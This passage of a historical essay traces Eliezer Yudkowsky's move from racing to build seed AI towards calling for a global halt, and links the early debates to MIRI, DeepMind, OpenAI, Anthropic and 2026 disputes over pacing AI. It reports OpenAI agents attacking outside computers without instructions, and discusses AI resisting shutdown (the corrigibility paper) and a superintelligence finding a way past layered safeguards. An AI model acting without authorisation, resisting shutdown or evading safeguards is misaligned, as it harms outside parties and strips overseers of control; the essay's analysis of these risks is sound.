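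Yudkowsky still gave a reason for speed in the post. He wrote that for humane life to survive, somebody had to build a Friendly AI before somebody else "hacks together" a self-improving program that wasn't Friendly. In 2000 he had wanted any seed AI to be built before nanotechnology, but now he wanted a Friendly AI to be built before other seed AIs.

### The account he gave in 2008

Yudkowsky published his recollections in September and October 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog he shared with Robin Hanson before LessWrong existed. The copies on the website Read the Sequences come from a later book edition, which uses the Singularity Institute's present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

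Yudkowsky dated his first doubt to 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled believing that if life had any meaning, building a superintelligence was right, so nobody had grounds to fight over it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless, and would have a reason to back a rival project that respected this wish. He thought Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute, would presumably rather live, and he did not want Atkins to pay for something he would regret. So he began working out how to write a fallback morality into an AI. He saw this as a small repair to a perfect theory, but it forced him to think about morality in technical detail for the first time.

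The year is right, but the posts suggest that Yudkowsky's change of mind began earlier and that others contributed more to it. Atkins began funding the Institute only in July 2000, and Yudkowsky had already described his default "suggestions" to den Otter in March. Bostrom had proposed a similar default in February 1999. Yudkowsky mentioned neither den Otter nor Bostrom in the essay. Concern for Atkins may explain why Yudkowsky started working on the problem full time that autumn, but it cannot have given him the idea.

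In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky wrote that in 2001 he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This let him admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, without facing the whole mistake at once. In retrospect, he thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything that rested on the mistake. Instead he gave up open-source development, repeated the usual arguments against relinquishment, and went on planning to write code as soon as the Institute had the money.

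The documents of 2001 support most of this account, including the Institute's plan to start programming late that year. They don't support his claim that until then he had assumed AI could not be dangerous. In January 2000 he had accepted even odds of extinction. He knew about the danger but thought builders could do nothing to reduce it, so it gave him no reason to slow down. He also dropped open source for practical reasons at the time, not because he feared careless people would copy the code.

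Yudkowsky dated the end of his old view to the moment he understood the general idea of an "optimization process", meaning anything that pushes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced this understanding to a science-fiction story he was trying to write about a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome to happen. He already thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. The effect in the story involved neither a mind nor evolution, and this third case made him look for what all three had in common.

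Such a process needs neither wisdom nor any view about which goals are worth having. With a different measure of success, the same process steers towards a different future. Once Yudkowsky saw this, he could work out what his design of the late 1990s would have done, to the extent that it was coherent enough to do anything. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. An AI that waits to learn what is worth doing gathers resources while it waits, and if there was nothing to learn, it would go on gathering them for ever.

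In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002 and wrote, "I knew I had to stop." Until then, he said, he had never felt that failure was really possible. He had accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but had assumed that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Now he saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if his arguments were good and his competitors were poor. He decided that he should have refused to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

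In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky also attributed his change of mind to a probability textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes derived his results by showing that they were the only consistent ones, rather than offering a collection of useful tools. Yudkowsky decided to hold his AI designs to that standard, found that none of his theories came close, and threw them out. He could not remember whether he read Jaynes before or after recognising his folly.

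The date of the change is uncertain by several months. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, on the LessWrong Wiki, puts the final step in 2003. In 2008 a reader could not tell whether the December 2002 remark about human enhancement came before or after the change. The dispute with Leitl suggests that the change came after June 2002, and the remark about humility "in the face of Nature" is similar enough to the language of 2008 to suggest a date before June 2003. The change had certainly happened by the end of 2004. The Institute's behaviour is consistent with this, since in 2005 it still had not begun a full-scale attempt to build its AI.

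### Why delay became worth more

Yudkowsky came to believe that builders had to give a seed AI good values, and that a hurried team would probably fail to do so. This gave him the same reason to wait that Bostrom had offered him in 1998.

Yudkowsky's other reason for haste was competition, and it depended on the same estimate. If every rival's AI would end in disaster, a team's chance of saving the world is the chance that it finishes first multiplied by the chance that its AI turns out well. If hurrying raises a team's chance of finishing first from 10 percent to 50 percent, it is the better choice as long as an AI built in a hurry is more than a fifth as likely to turn out well as one built carefully.

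The table adds a third option, a worldwide halt, with an 8 percent chance of lasting until people can build an AI that has a 50 percent chance of turning out well. The table assumes that everyone dies if the halt fails. All the figures are illustrative, and only the 30 percent comes from Yudkowsky.

| Chance that a hurried AI turns out well | Chance that a careful AI turns out well | Result of hurrying | Result of building carefully | Result of trying to halt everyone |
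|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4% |

The first row resembles his position in 2000, the second his position from about 2003, and the third his position two decades later. He could therefore move from favoring haste to favoring care, and then to favoring a halt, without becoming more optimistic about bans. In the last row, a halt is the best choice if it has more than a 1 percent chance of lasting.

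In 2008, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, pointed out the weakness of the middle position in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a small group that took on the harder problem with fewer methods would probably lose the race, and its work would then make no difference. He also thought that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things.

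Yudkowsky answered that research on Friendly AI was AI research that ruled out unstable designs, and that friendliness was not a module a team could add or leave out. He said that other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had solved, which looked to him like "automatic killers", and that nobody could see what the task required while worrying about rivals and time. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome faster.

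Nesov was right about the hurried team, but this did not help the careful team. If the careful team had no chance of finishing first, the "careful" column would also fall to zero. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also wrote about AI risk, allowed that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival can sometimes make sense, but warned that biased use of this argument leads to mistakes. Neither Nesov nor Yudkowsky explained how to stop the reckless rival.

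### From a careful builder to no builders

For years after he changed his mind, Yudkowsky still intended to build an AI. In December 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background and finally disappearing. He saw himself as one of its possible programmers, and said he was not allowed to write such a personal preference into it. He had not come to support regulation either. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that he had earlier been more or less right about the harm government would do, but that his old hopes for science and private industry now looked equally misguided.

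In a 2016 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, published in Scientific American as *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky suggested a closed Manhattan Project for AI on an island. This was an intermediate step. It would have dealt with Legg's objection by removing the competition, but somebody would still have been building AI.

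By then companies were making rapid progress with neural networks, programs whose abilities come from huge numbers of internal settings that are adjusted automatically during training. The programs' makers cannot fully explain these settings. Yudkowsky had resolved in 2004 to use only algorithms he understood, and by that standard no leading project was fit to continue. In April 2022 he wrote on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the problem in time.

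On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Thousands of people had just signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted states to shut down the big computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved.

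Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expanded the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "anyone" in the title includes careful teams, even their own. They argue that companies grow AIs instead of designing them, and that training an AI until it behaves well does not determine what it will want once it can do as it likes. They propose a treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 outside international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

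### Leitl's rule and the treaty

In the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. In 2000 he had attacked Leitl for saying he would bomb a laboratory that posed a convincing threat of Armageddon.

The two proposals differ in who decides and on what evidence. Leitl would have relied on the judgement of whoever was ready to act, after they had sought a few other opinions. Yudkowsky wants governments to agree on a limit, announce it, and use force only against a facility that breaks it. This answers much of his old objection that Leitl's rule would let anyone kill over a disagreement about technology. Inspectors would count chips and would not need to judge whether a laboratory's AI was friendly, which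 he had never trusted officials to do. The objection still partly applies to countries outside the treaty, which would face attack under a rule they had rejected.

He had also told Leitl that the destroyed AI might be the one that would have saved the world. This argument weakens as the AI's chance of turning out well falls. He put that chance at 30 percent in 2000 and close to zero by 2023. By the same logic he had used with Leitl, almost any chance of surviving without the AI was then enough to justify an attack.

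### Do the early errors count against him?

In 2008, a reader called Cormac asked Yudkowsky how far his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the fullest case that such failures should lower it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2022. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone and had developed many of the first arguments about it. But he found a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at every stage of Yudkowsky's career, including near-term extinction through nanotechnology and a good chance that his own small team would build advanced AI by 2010. Garfinkel later added that in a second version he would either drop or more explicitly defend his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky.

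Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work. He has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 a borderline case. In his 2008 essays, he wrote that his early errors led him to adopt stricter standards. He also hoped that his future self would look back on him as an idiot, since that would mean he was still learning.

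This is a fair answer to anyone who quotes the nanotechnology dates as Yudkowsky's present opinion. It works less well against Garfinkel, who was objecting to his habit of confidence, because Yudkowsky kept that habit after his view changed. In the December 2004 post, he dismissed a five-year run-up or twenty years of gradual economic development as something "people like to fantasize about", but AI companies have since had years of fast-growing sales before any takeoff.

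Yudkowsky's record of bad forecasts matters more for some of his conclusions than for others. He drew a rule from his own mistake, that people should not proceed without knowing that it is safe. This rule requires only that people are ignorant, and his bad forecasts are evidence of how little anyone knew. A commenter in 2008 objected that such a strict rule would block every powerful technology, since even the water wheel had some tiny chance of leading to disaster. To avoid that result, Yudkowsky has to show that the danger from AI is substantial, but not that it is nearly certain. Airstrikes that might start a nuclear war need a stronger case. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent instead of nearly 100 may still want to stop AI development, but has only about a fifth as much reason to risk a war over it.

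## What later AI safety communities took from the debates

By the time Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt, people from the mailing lists had founded research institutes, a yearly conference and a much larger discussion forum. They had also helped the founders of an AI company find an early investor. They demonstrably brought some ideas from the early debates with them. Other ideas look inherited, but later writers could easily have reached them on their own.

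### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The Singularity Institute still exists as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. In February 2006, Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder who had taken part in the lists' discussions, gave it $100,000, nearly three times what its 2004 fundraising drive had raised. The institute sold its name, web address and conference in December 2012 and took its current name the next month.

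MIRI's researchers worked mainly on the theory of safe AI, and some of that work continued from *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had wanted an AI to accept correction because it knew its goals might be wrong. In 2015 he, Nate Soares and two co-authors wrote a paper on this willingness to accept correction, which they called "corrigibility". They looked for a design that would let people switch an AI off without giving the AI a reason to stop them or to press the switch itself. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

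In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication in 2023. It now wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI had stated on early tax forms that its purpose was to create a self-improving AI. It kept its founder and his belief that superintelligence was important, but reversed his early advice to build it.

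### From SL4 to LessWrong

Yudkowsky brought the lists' subjects to a larger audience when he began writing on *Overcoming Bias* in 2006. He posted almost daily, and in 2009 his posts became the first material for LessWrong. When a member later proposed closing SL4, he found that LessWrong had about a thousand times as much traffic. Other SL4 members moved too, including Wei Dai, who had debated with Yudkowsky on the list and later helped develop decision theory on the new site.

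Many of the posts are about mistakes in reasoning rather than AI, but Yudkowsky's reason for writing them came from the earlier work. He had warned in 2001 that humanity might not get a second chance with AI, so people would have to reason correctly in advance instead of learning from failed attempts. He hoped to gather a community that could do this.

By the time Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about superintelligence for LessWrong's readers, he had stopped arguing that it should be built as soon as possible. Readers who later joined AI companies had already read about its dangers as well as its potential benefits.

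### Bostrom at Oxford

Bostrom became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Anders Sandberg, who had told the Extropians in 1999 that no inventor of nanotechnology would get far enough ahead to conquer the world, joined him there. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

That book brought the argument to wealthy readers. Ben Goertzel told Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* (2025) that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and many others in the technology industry had read it. Goertzel said Bostrom "took Eliezer's concepts and wrapped them up in a very acceptable way".

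The archived posts show that Bostrom deserves more credit than that, since in 1998 he was arguing for designed values and Yudkowsky was arguing against them. Yudkowsky may have influenced Bostrom on the order of technologies, because Yudkowsky's Plan put AI before nanotechnology two years before Bostrom's paper did.

### What the successors dropped

Later AI safety communities did not adopt the nanotechnology deadline, although Yudkowsky kept the idea of a race against other AI builders. He and his colleagues also abandoned the hope that a superintelligence would discover and follow an objective morality.

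The idea of a small private team also disappeared, at least among those who built powerful AI. The Plan described a staff of a couple of dozen, but by July 2026 more than 5,000 people on LinkedIn listed Anthropic as their employer.

The idea of a self-improving program is harder to trace to the debates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for AI's growing ability to build its successors. But Good had described the process in 1965, and engineers whose AI writes much of their code can see its beginnings for themselves.

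### Shane Legg, the Summits and DeepMind

The clearest personal link between the early disputes and a leading AI company is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. *A note on AGI as concept* (2022) reproduces a passage in which Goertzel recalled asking friends for a book title in about 2002. Legg, "an AI researcher who had worked for me previously", suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". MIT Technology Review likewise calls Legg a former Webmind employee, and Goertzel has placed the job in New York in the late 1990s. There is little reason to doubt that Legg worked for Goertzel, although the accounts may all come from the two men themselves.

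Legg's later contacts with Yudkowsky's circle are better evidence that he followed the mailing lists than his work for Goertzel, which does not show that he did. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *Shane Legg*, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By 2008 he was debating Friendly AI with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*. A newer copy of the entry adds a 2011 LessWrong interview about the danger of extinction.

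Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They needed funding, and the Singularity Summit was a good place to look for it. Thiel, Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil had started this yearly conference at Stanford in 2006. Bostrom, Max More and Eric Drexler spoke at the first one, and Goertzel and Robin Hanson spoke at later ones.

Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. The 2010 programme lists Legg, Hassabis and Yudkowsky as speakers, which supports part of this story. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with connecting DeepMind to Thiel and inspiring one of the company's founders.

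Thiel invested in DeepMind in 2010. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that by late 2012 he was unwilling to put in more because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funded AI safety research, invested later and on a smaller scale than some accounts imply. In a comment headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 percent.

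Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor about seven years after he stopped believing that seed AI should be built as soon as possible. DeepMind might have found another investor without him, but his circle helped the company start at a time when, as Legg remembers it, people at conferences rolled their eyes at the founders' ambition.

### Did the companies learn to race from the lists?

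Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in it. This is good evidence that Yudkowsky drew people into the field, but weaker evidence that the companies learned from him or the lists to build dangerous AI first because somebody worse otherwise would.

Yudkowsky had used one version of the argument on the lists in 1998, for any seed AI, and another in 2004, for Friendly AI.

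Altman made the same argument when OpenAI began. In a May 2015 email, later made public during a lawsuit, he told Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

But the argument is older than the lists. In 1988 Hans Moravec argued that intelligent machines threatened human existence but that people had to pursue them anyway, because a country that stopped developing technology would lose to its military or economic rivals. Half a century earlier, physicists had urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one.

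Competitors can also recognize the pressure to race from their own situation, without having read the Extropians list. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a standard problem in game theory. Each of two players does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

Companies would probably come up with the argument on their own, so a company's use of it is only weak evidence that the lists influenced that company. Suppose a company had a 95 percent chance of using the argument if the lists had influenced it, and an 80 percent chance if they had not. If the probability of influence started at 50 percent, hearing the company use the argument would raise it only to 54 percent. Names, meetings and borrowed texts are much better evidence of influence.

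There is little evidence that the debates influenced Anthropic. Chris Olah, one of its founders, spoke at the 2012 Summit, but by then the Summit's organisers were warning against careless AI. Amodei says he entered the field in 2014 because he had seen AI progress and hoped it would help cure disease. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) rejected "doomerism", meaning thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He has reasons to distance himself from Yudkowsky, so his account does not rule out some influence.

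Altman's email suggests that the circle may have contributed most to the race by helping to create a competitor. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first investor, Google bought DeepMind, and Altman wanted someone other than Google to win. None of these steps required anyone to pass on an argument.

In late 2023, Thiel reportedly warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in AI safety. Thiel had heard both sides of the debate early on. Goertzel remembers spending a day at a San Francisco hotel trying to interest Thiel in AGI while Yudkowsky was telling Thiel that it would kill everybody.

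### Hostile histories

Several recent writers treat these connections as a reason for distrust. Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argued that both have a flexible scheme that survives failed predictions, a promise to those who see a hidden truth, and a hope of salvation. The comparison fits the Singularitarians' habit of moving their predicted dates. It does not show that the forecasts are false, and Heaven said he did not mean to dismiss the field's real results. A year later, Amodei described AI as already contributing to its own development.

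Other critics say that the warnings helped the industry. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have sped up AI development as much as anyone. It cites an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, who was not part of the circle around the mailing lists. The DeepMind introductions and Altman's remark would be better evidence for this claim.

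The broadest of these histories places the Singularitarians in a family of movements that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Summarizing their work, Globaia writes that many LessWrong members concluded that a well-trained mind could do the most good by working on AI, which explains how the site recruited people for the field. The TESCREAL label is less helpful for explaining what those recruits did in it, because it covers both people who build AI and people who want to ban it.

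Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever* also begins with Yudkowsky, as Farrell (2025) notes in his review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Two critics returned to the subject in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) saw an apparently coordinated effort by the TESCREAL movements to publicise the resignation. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accused the rationalist community of fostering salvation stories, abusive experiments and sympathy for autocracy, and argued that the public should know this before trusting its former members on AI. Such a record may be a reason to deny people power, but it cannot show whether an AI would be dangerous.

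### The old disputants in January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More met online to argue about AI again. The fullest account is Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer watched the recording and describes himself as firmly in the pro-AI camp. He often reports what "other participants" thought without naming them, so the article is a better guide to the range of opinion than to who held which view.

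Max More's position had changed little since his reply to Bill Joy in 2000. He stressed the danger of not using AGI, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI might prevent that. Yudkowsky had moved to the opposite side and now called Friendly AI a failed project, because developers cannot inspect the reasoning of today's systems and so have little chance of giving them the right values.

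The others recommended several imperfect safeguards instead of one perfect one. They called this the "Swiss cheese" model, because a hole in one slice rarely lines up with holes in all the rest. If four safeguards each fail 20 percent of the time, independently, all four fail together only 0.16 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the assumption of independence, because a superintelligence trying to get through would look for a route past all four at once. A fifth safeguard would then add little.

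Yudkowsky also repeated his call for a treaty backed by airstrikes on data centres, with the United States and China ready to carry them out. He would count this as a success even if it started a conventional war, as long as humanity survived. Some participants preferred a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases. The Extropians had a similar argument in 1999 over whether active shields could stop nanotechnological weapons.

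More than twenty years later, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which Bostrom made famous. Vita-More said that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, but that they were "not aligned."

### The 2026 dispute over pace

Six months later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

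The signatories wanted governments to make a joint slowdown possible, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Legg had made a similar point in 2008, when he warned that a careful team would lose the race.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with a count of its signatories. They made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, based on staff totals from LinkedIn. The letter therefore shows that many prominent researchers were worried, but not that most employees agreed.

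Soares criticised the letter's wording clause by clause. The signatories had written that a better future was "not guaranteed". He replied that experts were arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2 to 20 percent or above 90, and that officials would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed like that. He also thought "security measures" would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz shared much of his concern but defended the vagueness, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

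In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without instructions. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models to examine, he believed, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

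This was a new answer to the question Bostrom and Yudkowsky had debated in 1998 of whether waiting improves the odds. Amodei agreed with Bostrom that it can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the view of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. But he argued that the useful time to wait comes late, when there is something to study. By that reasoning, a long delay around 2000 would have been nearly worthless. Early theory still had some value, since Yudkowsky found the flaw in his own design by thinking about it, with no working AI to examine.

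Amodei also described Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", meaning that a successful company can set an example that competitors have to copy to attract staff and customers. He denied that it meant rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. But he still applied the race argument to hostile governments. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

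How much that fear should count depends on how much worse the rival would be. In a hypothetical example, a leading company's AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if it launches now and 90 percent if it waits a year. If a rival's AI would have only a 60 percent chance of turning out well, waiting is better as long as the rival's chance of overtaking is less than one in three. If the rival's AI would also have an 80 percent chance of turning out well, waiting is better even when the rival is very likely to overtake. An agreement that slows both of them removes most of the difficulty, which is why the signatories and Amodei emphasize coordination so much.

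In November Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Several positions in this dispute closely resemble positions in the earlier debates, though only Yudkowsky's and More's come from someone who took part in both.

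| Early position | Closest position in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: build seed AI before nanotechnology | Amodei: build powerful AI before authoritarian states do | Amodei wants the leaders to slow down as well |
| Den Otter: hold AI back until people can upload | Yudkowsky and Soares: stop superhuman AI by treaty | They want to save everyone, not to become Powers |
| Hibbard: license AI projects and place inspectors in them | Amodei: require audits and resident evaluators | Inspectors now have capable systems to examine |
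| Leitl: destroy a laboratory that threatens everyone | Yudkowsky: bomb data centres that break a treaty | Governments decide, under a rule announced beforehand |
| More: refuse to relinquish AI | More: use AGI against ageing | Very little |

The question of whom to trust also returned. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Hibbard had raised much the same objection to the Singularity Institute in 2003. Evaluators with employee-level access would partly answer this objection, provided the company could not choose or dismiss them.

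Some elected officials did not want to take the decision away from the companies. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Competition law complicates this because regulators may treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

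Critics closer to MIRI objected to Amodei's confidence that careful companies would succeed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complained that Amodei asserted it without arguing for it. A few months' wait between models could make a large difference if good practice is enough. But Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals, in which case companies could use those months to test properly and still build something that kills everyone.
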